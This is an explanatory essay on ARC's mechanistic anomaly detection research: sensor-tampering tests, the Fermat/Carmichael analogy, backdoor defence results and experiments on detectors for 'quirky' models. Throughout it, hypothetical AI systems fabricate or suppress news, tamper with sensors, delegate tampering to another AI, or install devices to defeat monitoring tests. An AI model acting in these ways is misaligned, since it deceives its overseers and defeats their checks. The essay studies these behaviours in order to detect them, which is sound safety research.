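Developers could avoid defining "the usual reason" if they had a second model they already trusted. ARC often studies this simpler case, which it calls safe distillation. The trusted model, T, reasons at length before answering. The developers train a faster and smarter model, U, to give the same answers, but U may be a schemer that will stop doing so after training. An anomaly is then any case in which U does something T would not have done. The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes to answer, so it can't run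 T and compare.

For the AI journalist, T might study the footage for a day before writing a story, while U files one within a minute. If T could report on coups, there would be no argument about whether a coup counts as an anomaly.

Matolcsi agrees that this is strictly easier than the full problem, but he doesn't see how T helps to build the detector. The vague plan was to find parts of U that correspond to parts of T. In his example, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, which would take impossibly long, and U is just a very good player. They often choose the same move, but U's activations need not correspond to any part of T's search, so it is unclear how comparing the two would reveal that U had made a bad move on purpose.

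He thinks more realistic pairs would be nearly as hard to match. T might write pages of reasoning while U answers in a single pass through the network. If the models can also search the web or consult people, they agree partly because of what the web pages contain and how the people behave, which no analysis of the networks alone would reveal. The 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that explanations must include facts about the outside world, such as the fact that a calculator gives accurate answers. ARC would learn these facts by training something to predict them. The researcher felt fairly good about this part of the plan, but said it had received less attention than the rest.

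### Checking why two sensors agree

Christiano and Xu's earlier idea for dealing with real novelty was to apply the detector to only part of the chain of events. Suppose an AI has always protected its diamond by building walls against robbers. Then the devil appears, and the only way to keep the diamond safe is to beat him at chess. Xu told Filan that the diamond may be in the vault for any reason, including a victory at chess, as long as it appears on camera "for the normal reason", which is that the diamond is there and the camera works.

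A commenter on Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center objected that a new cancer drug can't work for the normal reason, because no drug has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but that the reason the patient stays healthy can be new.

On this view, a coup may also happen for any reason, so the detector should ignore its causes and check only how it gets into the story. This makes the journalist an easier case than the military command, whose whole job is to devise a response. But an unusual event may require an unusual way of reporting, for example if the journalist has to distrust one of its cameras for the first time.

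The detector must then find where the causes of the event end and the observation of it begins. Christiano thinks this is impossible with a single sensor, because "the diamond is there" is just one link in a long chain of causes behind the picture. With two sensors, he looks for the earliest point where their chains meet.

Xu's version has a camera that recognises the diamond and a scale that registers its weight. In training, the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, they would detect it together a quarter of the time. They do so half the time, because the same diamond affects both. An explanation of the training data has to include this common cause. It can leave out both sensors malfunctioning at once, because that happens so rarely. Xu suggests that an explanation should cover about 99.9 per cent of what happened in training.

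Suppose a robber appears for the first time, and the AI can either build a wall or tamper with both sensors. Developers look for an explanation that accounts for the training data and each sensor's new reading, then ask whether it must also account for the agreement between the two sensors.

| The AI's action | Why the camera shows a diamond | Why the scale shows its weight | Must the explanation cover their agreement? |
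|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a wall | The wall kept the diamond there | The wall kept the diamond there | Yes, through the common cause from training |
| Tampers with both sensors | The AI altered the camera | The AI altered the scale | No, it can leave out simultaneous faults |

The wall therefore passes and the tampering fails, even though the AI has never built a wall before. To show why this matters, Xu gives the AI five levers that each cost $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds the wall, the fourth sets off one sensor, and the fifth sets off the other. A search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors will choose tampering for $2 over a wall for $3. The extra test rules out tampering, so the search has to choose the wall.

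Filan pointed out that "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" is also a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so the explanation must also include how the AI altered each sensor. He admitted that he found this part confusing.

Filan also asked about harmless improvements. An AI that helped the people watching the cameras concentrate would change how often they agreed. Xu suggested introducing such changes slowly. For example, people could use five familiar cameras to check a sixth, then assemble a new trusted set that included all six.

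### What half a deception looks like

ARC later considered a related test, based on what Matolcsi calls the fragility of sensor tampering. If tampering stops halfway, the sensors give inconsistent readings, which generally doesn't happen when an honest action stops halfway.

Suppose a predictor can forecast what the cameras will show after any list of actions. Developers delete some of the actions from the AI's plan and run the predictor again. If the plan was to defend the diamond honestly, they might delete the step that locks the door. The robber then takes the diamond, and every camera shows an empty pedestal. This is a bad outcome, but the cameras agree. If the plan was to tamper with two cameras, deleting one step leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. The test flags a plan if any selection of its steps would make the cameras disagree.

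The nanobot defence should pass this test. With only half its swarm, the AI might lose the diamond, but all the cameras would show that the diamond was gone. The detector would not need to have seen nanobots before.

Suppose the AI journalist can control four cameras along the motorway from Rostov. The road is empty, but the journalist wants to report a column of tanks, so it inserts fake footage into all four feeds. Each insertion can be kept or deleted, which gives 16 combinations. If all four are kept, every camera shows tanks, and if all four are deleted, every camera shows an empty road. In the other 14 combinations, some cameras show the column while others show an empty road at times when the column should have been passing.

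Now suppose the tanks are real and the journalist turns each of the four cameras towards the road to film them. If developers delete two of these steps, two cameras show tanks and the other two still show the fields they faced before. The editors would have less evidence, but none of it would conflict.

The test applies to a journalist that alters the footage. If the journalist only wrote a false story, four cameras would still show an empty road, and anyone who watched the feeds could see that the story was false.

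### Four objections to the repair

Matolcsi calls the idea clever but raises four objections. One is that nobody knows how to carry it out. Deleting half the steps would be easy if the AI wrote its plans in English, but ARC has to allow for plans in an internal code that people can't read. Crude deletions might still reveal something, and Matolcsi strongly supports experiments of this kind, including adding random noise to a model's activations. But he doesn't see what ARC's work on explanations adds to them. He had the impression that ARC added the idea to its programme after realising that the original proposal failed in new situations, though he invites correction.

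The number of selections also doubles with each step in the plan, so 40 steps give more than a trillion (2⁴⁰). Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably avoid trying them all. In the example with four cameras, a random selection would expose the deception 14 times in 16.

Delegation is a harder problem. If the journalist hires a contractor or builds another AI to alter all four feeds, its plan has only one step. Every camera shows tanks if developers keep that step and an empty road if they delete it, so no selection of steps produces a contradiction.

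ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of whole actions. One part might be that the contractor alters the first camera and another that the contractor alters the second, so deleting either would reveal the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this was supposed to work. An explanation of an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent if those facts were deleted.

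The 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* addresses a related concern about an AI that builds another AI to do its job. The researcher agrees that the first AI would be unsure whether the new one was aligned, meaning whether it would do what it was supposed to. ARC's methods are meant to align current kinds of AI and offer no guarantee about the systems those AIs build. This concedes much of the objection, since a detector would find little in a journalist that couldn't tell how its contractor obtained the footage.

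Someone other than the AI may be tampering with the sensors. Suppose a robber tries to steal a diamond the AI is guarding and fake the camera feeds, and the AI prevents both. If developers test the AI by deleting half of its defence, the robber fakes some cameras but not others. The cameras then contradict each other, so the test flags the AI even though it was honest.

This could easily happen to the journalist during a coup, when both sides have reasons to interfere with the cameras. Suppose hackers replace all four feeds with footage of an empty road, and the journalist restores the real pictures of the tanks. If developers delete two of the repairs, two cameras show tanks and two show an empty road, just as when the journalist was inventing the tanks. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

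## Could the two ways of reporting be indistinguishable even from the inside?

Every detector the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered requires that an honest story and a fabrication come from different mechanisms, and that some reasonably fast program can tell which mechanism produced a given story. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano questions whether such a program always exists. He suggests that two mechanisms could be clearly different even though no efficient program could tell which one was at work. He had no confirmed example, and the closest he could find was a method for recognising prime numbers.

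### A test that 561 passes

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. You choose a random number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n, and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, the power is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the power is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. Every prime passes for every a. A composite number that passes by luck will usually fail with a different a.

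The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a theorem of Fermat's, that if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So a² leaves 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases. Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore on division by 561. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders for that prime are 0.)

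A prime passes the Fermat primality test because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 also passes, because subtracting 1 from any of its prime factors (3, 11 and 17) happens to give a divisor of 560. Christiano treats these as two mechanisms with the same output.

The Miller–Rabin test can tell them apart by looking at earlier steps in the calculation. It starts from 2⁵⁶⁰ and keeps halving the exponent.

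| Power | Remainder on division by 561 | By 3 | By 11 | By 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The square of 2¹⁴⁰ is 2²⁸⁰, so 67 must be a square root of 1 in this arithmetic, and indeed 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. For x = 67, the product is 66 × 68, and 561 divides neither factor, so 561 is not prime.

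### From numbers to news

Christiano's comparison is with a model that predicts whether a camera will show smiling people. The last column of the table extends it to an AI journalist that drafts many stories, checks internally whether they read like reports of the footage, and files one that passes.

| Prime numbers | Christiano's camera | The AI journalist |
|---|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The model predicts smiling faces on camera | A draft passes the internal check |
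| The number is prime | Happy people are in front of the camera | The draft describes what the footage shows |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera | The draft is a fabrication |
| A search for a passing number with some further property | A search for a feasible action that leads to smiling faces | A search for a passing draft that will make the front page |
| The Miller–Rabin test | An efficient way to recognise tampering | An efficient way to recognise fabrication |

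The search makes the rare exceptions dangerous. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes for every a is almost certainly prime. But suppose someone asks a computer for a number above 3 that passes for every a and whose digits add up to 12. No such number is prime, because 3 divides any number with that digit sum. The first answer the computer finds is 561. Similarly, the journalist's check might work on ordinary days, when most drafts that pass are faithful, and fail when its editors want a dramatic story and the footage shows an empty road.

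In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano expects this pressure to grow. If hostile AI systems make it harder to keep people safe, actions that only make people look safe will eventually outnumber actions that actually protect them.

A model can deliberately exploit a trick only if it can predict the trick's effects. Here it correctly predicts that the false story will pass, so a search for stories that pass can find it. The model is therefore not merely ignorant, as a journalist would be if fooled by a trick nobody had seen before.

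### Why a better test does not come for free

The Miller–Rabin test exists, so prime numbers are not a true case of indistinguishable mechanisms. Christiano worries that training might find something like the Fermat test but nothing like Miller–Rabin. People were in that position until the 1970s.

Another strong test, AKS, is closer in form to the Fermat test. It replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a symbol with no fixed value, and compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ, keeping only each coefficient's remainder when divided by n. If n is prime, the two agree. For example, (1 + X)³ is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the middle terms vanish because 3 divides their coefficients. But (1 + X)⁴ contains 6X², and 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so 4 fails. A randomised version treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r to keep the calculation short for large numbers.

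Even so, there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into either of the stronger ones. Both are somewhat more complicated, so learning them from scratch might be much harder. Christiano hopes for a shortcut, such as an instruction to randomize certain parts of the Fermat test. If that instruction took fewer parameters than the test itself, a search that could find the test might also find the instruction. He thinks this is plausible, especially for AKS. But he calls it a tall order for a general method to rediscover, without using any facts about numbers, something people learned about primes only in the 1970s.

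### Why Christiano put the chance at 20 per cent

ARC's preferred plan at the time was to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of this claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

He had some reasons for hope. It would be odd for a calculation to contain a hidden structure that affected its output but that nobody could detect, and he knew of no example. But a calculation can show that a structure exists without finding it. The Fermat test can show that a number has factors without identifying them. Mathematicians can also use a determinant, a single number calculated from a grid, to show that every worker can be paired with a suitable job, without producing the pairing.

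His estimate was low mainly because the claim is so broad. It would apply to every possible calculation, with consequences for number theory and the physics of changing systems as well as neural networks. The lack of counterexamples was not strong evidence either, since nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Without a definition, a counterexample is hard to search for and easy to dismiss by redrawing the boundary between mechanisms.

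The estimate therefore does not mean that there is a 20 per cent chance that fabrication is detectable, because particular kinds of fabrication might be easy to detect even if the general claim is false.

### What failure would mean for other methods

If no efficient procedure could recognise fabrication, MAD would fail, and so would most of its rivals. Friedl and colleagues showed that even with perfect feedback, training may not produce an honest reporter rather than an evaluation simulator, but in this case there would be no honest reporter to produce. Christiano argues that developers could not then train a model to say whether people were really safe, even with correct labels for arbitrarily complicated situations.

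Interpretability would not help either. Someone who followed every multiplication in the Fermat test would still not learn from it whether a large number was prime or a Carmichael number. Likewise, researchers might understand in detail how the journalist checks its drafts and still be unable to tell which drafts were made up.

Another proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The debaters would struggle if the best forecasts came from a predictor that nobody, including them, could question about tampering. Christiano thinks this might make the resulting system less capable than its competitors rather than deceptive. He adds that a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic too if developers didn't coordinate, presumably because some would choose the more capable but riskier system.

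This discussion is about methods meant to work no matter how capable AI becomes. Christiano allows that people might be able to manage the problem for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

### Would the journalist know that it was fabricating?

Suppose the journalist understands "this happened" only as "this draft passes my internal check", and it files a story about a convoy that was not in the footage. The story may be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, since the journalist finds no other answer more probable. It is still a fabrication, because the footage does not support it. If the editor asked whether the convoy was real, the journalist would have nothing more accurate to report.

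Christiano accepts that such a model in some sense "doesn't know" whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. He calls the situation extremely weird and says one could decline to count it as a failure of alignment, or of ELK. He advises against this while "knowledge" has no clear definition, because people could explain away any failure by saying the model did not know. A model that competently caused a disaster without knowing it was doing so would be as dangerous as one that knew.

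By contrast, an AI journalist that suppresses news of a coup out of allegiance to the government has to work out which events would embarrass the government and whether they happened. Its network must therefore contain some procedure for recognising the stories it falsifies, even if nobody outside can find that procedure.

### Better sensors

Christiano considers what developers could do if distinct mechanisms were indistinguishable. One option is to make tampering harder than doing the job properly, by using many redundant sensors and having teams study how an attacker might fool them. For the journalist, this could mean more cameras on the road from Rostov, satellite pictures, and copies of the footage held by several organisations. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world that succeeded and left no trace. People also would not need to prove what had happened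 from the sensor records. With help from other AI systems, they would only need to decide whether someone might have tampered with the records, and they could treat anything odd as suspicious.

He worries mainly about what counts as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that seized the data centre could rewrite the file, and no number of cameras would help. He also dislikes the prospect of a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage stopped them.

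Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes other ways extra sensors could fail. Developers might keep some cameras secret from the model and show their footage only to the people who judge its answers. But the model might deduce that the cameras exist, predict what they show, and answer as a person who had seen all the footage would. Developers might instead train a model to predict the reading of any sensor they describe, then ask it about cameras they never installed. But the model may know that no such camera exists and infer from the description only that something strange is going on, so its prediction could be useless.

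Investigating afterwards has problems too. The investigators' instruments may be compromised, or the AI that proposes the experiment may use it to tamper. Nor is it reliable to treat a situation as suspicious whenever a short series of actions makes something look wrong. That test assumes that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch, but thorough tampering may take many steps to expose. Suppose an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a situation that takes N steps to expose. Exposure then takes 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, and 300 steps after 3,100. In an untouched room, an AI could tamper and then expose its own work in little more than 100 steps, so the room with 3,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

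The same post raises an objection to tests that alter part of a plan, like the one that deletes some of its steps. An AI could begin by installing a device that cuts the AI's power if any of its next 50,000 actions differ from the plan. Any alteration would then stop the tampering instead of making it visible. Like the post's other examples, this shows that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely.

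### Tampering that requires trying

Sensors that can withstand deliberate tampering by an AI may be impossible to build, but it is much easier to build ones that can't be fooled by accident. Random actions would almost never produce matching false footage on 40 cameras. If tampering happened anyway, the actions must have been chosen to cause it, and whatever chose them might contain a way to recognise such actions.

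It is hard to show that a system that proposes plans must distinguish tampering from honest work. If a predictor can foresee success without making that distinction, the system might also find successful plans without making it. Still, the prime number example does not carry over easily to systems that propose plans, and Christiano takes this as a sign that the problem may be different.

Delegation is also a difficulty here, because an AI can always build another AI to do the tampering. Christiano replies that if the new AI has to tamper deliberately, it contains an efficient way of recognising the tampering, which developers might be able to use.

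Christiano's remaining idea is to define what it means for a model to know something, design detectors for tampering that the model knows about, and then check that the model understands its situation well enough. A model that understands in mechanical detail how cameras and roads work may be unable to mistake a fake convoy for a real one the way the Fermat test wrongly passes 561 as prime. Being prime may be unusual in having so little internal structure to understand. Christiano calls this approach a vague catch-all, but it makes the problem partly empirical. Developers could monitor how hard it is for a model to answer questions about what is happening, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning.

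### Later results on hidden triggers

Formal results have since appeared for a related problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game:

- An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f, which answers yes or no to each input.
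- Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
- The attacker builds a new function f* that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
- A defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function.

In the journalist's case, f might compute whether footage shows a coup, and the trigger could be the footage of one particular coup. The trigger has to be picked at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered functions impossible to tell apart.

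With unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win. The defender uses other inputs to predict what the original function would have answered, compares this with the actual answer, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. The probability of error is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of answers the attacker changes, multiplied by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the error is on the order of one in 1,000.

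With realistic computing power, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general circuits, which can carry out any calculation of reasonable length. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a detector that works on every possible network is probably infeasible.

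They also found a case in which looking inside is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and then gives an answer. For trees of reasonable size and evenly distributed inputs, the defender needs only about as much time as the tree takes to answer once. The inside of a tree is informative because a change that affects almost no inputs will usually be on a long branch. If each question splits the inputs in half, only about one in a million reaches the end of a branch with 20 questions.

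Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that when attackers plant examples in the training data, the planted pattern is indistinguishable from a natural one without assumptions about the structure of the data. For example, a rule that footage with a certain logo means a quiet day could be sabotage or a real regularity. By assuming that the planted pattern was the strongest one in the data, they built a detector that had theoretical guarantees and worked in practice. This supports Christiano's view that if the general approach fails, developers will have to find something more specific that sets tampering apart.

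None of these results is the counterexample he was looking for. In the backdoor game, an efficient way to recognise the trigger always exists, which is to compare the input with x*, but the defender has to find x* in the finished function. The results also concern deliberate attackers, whereas a journalist might learn to deceive through ordinary training. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

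### Watching the training

The proof about circuits relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two equally long programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Most cryptographers believe it is possible. According to ARC's 2026 overview, if someone scrambled a neural network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. There is no suggestion that ordinary training does this, but ARC wants methods that would still work if it did.

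Its plan is to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. The record would serve as advice for a program that estimates how often the network will behave catastrophically. If the network learned a scientific fact that no human knew and later used it in a harmful plan, the advice would already contain that fact. For the journalist, the record might include the moment it learned that its editors believe the defence ministry.

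ARC has also studied this kind of advice in a more abstract setting, through a conjecture about circuits with properties that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. ARC's Jacob Hilton explains that the checking program only has to use the advice to distinguish circuits that might have the property from random ones, so the advice does not have to be a proof. The conjecture is still unproven, and ARC says it does not fully understand how watching a network's training relates to describing its structure.

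Researchers can study this question with the backdoor game. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, lists several open versions of the game. In one, the defender sees the attacker's calculations, as a stand-in for observing training. This would make the defender's job much easier in the original game, because the attacker has to handle the trigger to insert it.

A newsroom that bought a finished journalist from another company would need that company's training record and would have to trust it. Even a complete record covers only what the network learned. Editors could use it to expose a deliberate liar even if the finished weights were unreadable. But if training had produced only the journalist's equivalent of the Fermat test, the record would contain no better test for them to use.

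## How well do anomaly detectors catch the switch in experiments?

Researchers don't have AI journalists that sometimes lie about coups to study, so they test anomaly detectors on models they have trained to switch between two ways of answering. They give the detector a trusted set but no labelled examples of the other behaviour. Editors whose AI journalist had not yet covered a coup would be in the same position, because they would have no examples of it lying about one to give the detector.

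In his AXRP (2023) interview, Xu said he wanted "some sort of guarantee" that a system reasons the same way in new conditions as in familiar ones. Such a guarantee would require a kind of explanation that ARC has not yet found for real networks. The detectors in these experiments instead use statistics to produce a score, which does not provide that guarantee.

### Distance from the usual pattern

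The basic detector runs the model on the trusted set and records some of its activations. It calculates their averages, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, a grid containing the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. When a new case produces the activations x, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x − μ lists how far each activation is from its average. Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common in the trusted set and more weight to rare ones. With a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations it is from its average.

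Suppose a detector reads two numbers from the AI journalist: how many vehicles the network finds in its footage, and how many its story mentions. After rescaling, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because the stories usually mention what the footage shows. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

| Story | Vehicles found, x₁ | Vehicles mentioned, x₂ | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
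|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convoy, fully reported | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Convoy left out | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Armed column during a coup, fully reported | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Neither number in the second row is unusual on its own. Trusted footage often contains somewhat more vehicles than average, and trusted stories often mention somewhat fewer, but the two rarely happen together. The suppressed story therefore scores more than twice as high as the faithful report of a large convoy.

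In the third row, the journalist reports the coup faithfully, but the detector scores its story as more anomalous than the suppressed one because the column is much larger than any in the trusted set. In this example, this happens whenever the column's size is more than about 4.4 standard deviations above average. The kind of explanation Christiano wanted would pass the faithful report regardless of the column's size.

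### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test that later studies have reused. They took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights and trained a separate copy of each one on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when a question contained the name Alice, and the answer given by a fixed but faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

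Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he thinks that 12 + 14 = 36. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, and that it has more than 30,000 inhabitants if its country is one of the ten most populous. These rules often give the right answer, so a correct answer does not show which method the model used.

Mallen and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. In the main tests, they trained the detectors on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. Alice's answers to hard questions are like a faithful report on a coup, because they are unfamiliar to the detector but come from the normal way of answering.

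They first tested whether the model still represented the correct answer while answering as Bob. They trained simple probes on Alice's questions to predict her answers. Such a probe could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, because for Alice the two are the same. On Bob's questions the two differ, and most probes in the middle layers still indicated the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's false one.

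Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's a probe could recover. On hard questions, a probe that followed Bob had an AUROC of 0.53 and one that followed Alice had 0.87. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap. When the difficulty stayed the same, it recovered 89 per cent. Varying the wording of the questions made the task harder. For Mistral 7B, the average recovery across methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

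The anomaly detector combined the probe outputs from every layer and measured their Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy examples. It then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and it was almost perfect on several kinds of arithmetic. Scores were lower on questions about capital cities, authors and science, where the models had not learned to behave very differently as Bob.

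An AUROC of 0.95 is high, but the test was easier than the journalist's case. Every normal example contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name and nothing else about how the model reached its answer.

The AUROC also doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Alice's easy answers score below 3, her hard answers score between 6 and 8, and Bob's hard answers score between 9 and 12. Every hard answer from Bob scores above every hard answer from Alice, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But developers who have only the easy answers might set the threshold at 3, which would flag all the hard answers, including Alice's. In a newsroom, even an excellent detector could likewise raise false alarms on the day of a coup.

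### More names and a second model

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, made the test harder by replacing the two names with many. It put some of the Alice-like names in the trusted set and kept others for the test, so a detector could no longer work just by checking whether a name was in the trusted set. The original detector did significantly worse on this version.

They then compared two kinds of detector. An online detector has only the trusted set and must evaluate each new answer as it arrives. An offline detector also has a large batch of unlabeled new answers and can search for groups among them. An editor deciding whether to publish the first story about a coup needs an online detector. An offline one could help later, once the newsroom has an archive of stories to re-examine.

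On Mistral 7B, the best online detector, which applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to the activations, had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best offline detector had 0.94. If the scores for good and bad stories followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch only about 48 per cent of the bad stories at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

The Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten subjects but averaged just under 0.6 on the other three: science questions, the tone of reviews, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. An editor would need to know whether coups belong with the seven or the three, and the experiment gives no way to tell.

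One result from the questions about city populations was hopeful. When EleutherAI plotted the activations from a middle layer, Bob's answers differed from Alice's along one direction, while her hard answers differed from her easy ones mostly along another. For this subject at least, a new method and a new kind of question affected the network's activations differently. If the same were true of the journalist's activations, a detector could learn to ignore the direction associated with new conditions. But similar plots for the review questions showed no separation between Alice and Bob in the middle layer.

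Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended these tests to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors they tried, with the best in brackets.

| Subject | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
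| Addition | Raise the first digit of the sum by one | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | Go by the size of the country's population | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres | Go by longitude | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Implication or contradiction | Look for words such as "not" | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Tone of reviews | Look for words from a list of positive ones | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
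| Science questions | Check whether the answer appears in a given passage | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

The best results are optimistic, because picking the best detector requires knowing which answers are Bob's. Some of the scores on Llama are low because Llama had not properly learned to answer differently as Bob on hemispheres, science questions, or implication and contradiction. But it had learned to do so on city populations, and detectors that worked very well there on Mistral scored close to chance on Llama. So a newsroom that replaced its journalist's underlying model could not assume that the old detector still worked.

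Combining several detectors did not help much, because they tended to fail on the same subjects. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another detector based on activations. Johnston and colleagues found that attribution patching was more independent. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if one part of the network had behaved as it does on average. A detector that uses these estimates is closer to the reasons for an answer, because it gives little weight to activations that don't affect the output.

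Johnston and colleagues applied one scoring rule to both Mistral's activations and these estimated effects. On implication and contradiction, its AUROC was 0.51 with the activations and 0.96 with the estimated effects. On most other subjects the estimated effects were less useful, and simply combining them with activations brought no overall improvement.

The detectors also flagged Bob's answers when Bob was right. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. A detector of mechanisms should do this, since it ought to flag a journalist that invents a story which happens to be true. However, the detector may have been responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule itself. The two always occurred together, so we can't tell from these scores which one it detected.

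Two subjects provided an accidental test of changed conditions. In the science questions, over 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99 per cent were "false" in the hard set, and detectors did little better than chance on Mistral. The same reversal occurred in the city populations, but there the detectors did very well. A drastic change in the correct answers may therefore make a detector fail, but it does not always do so.

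Even the hard questions were new only to the detector. Johnston and colleagues had trained the models on hard questions under both kinds of name, so each model already had a practised way of answering them. An AI journalist covering its first coup would have no such practice. It might have to combine familiar skills in an unfamiliar way, and these experiments do not show how a detector would score that. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but not yet where they are high.

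### When all the sensors are wrong

None of the experiments with quirky models involves a falsified instrument. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault and newsroom examples. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted cases, but in the untrusted cases they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure.

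The simplest collection consists of short computer programs based on the example of the diamond in the vault. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, lets a protector and a robber act, and then measures the vault's maximum shine and hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

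Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. The model did this well for the diamond programs, with an AUROC of 0.97, so it must have taken tampering into account to some extent. The detector then had to use the model's activations to separate real successes from fake ones, because every measurement was positive in both groups. The detector could also use the untrusted cases, but had no labels showing which ones were fake.

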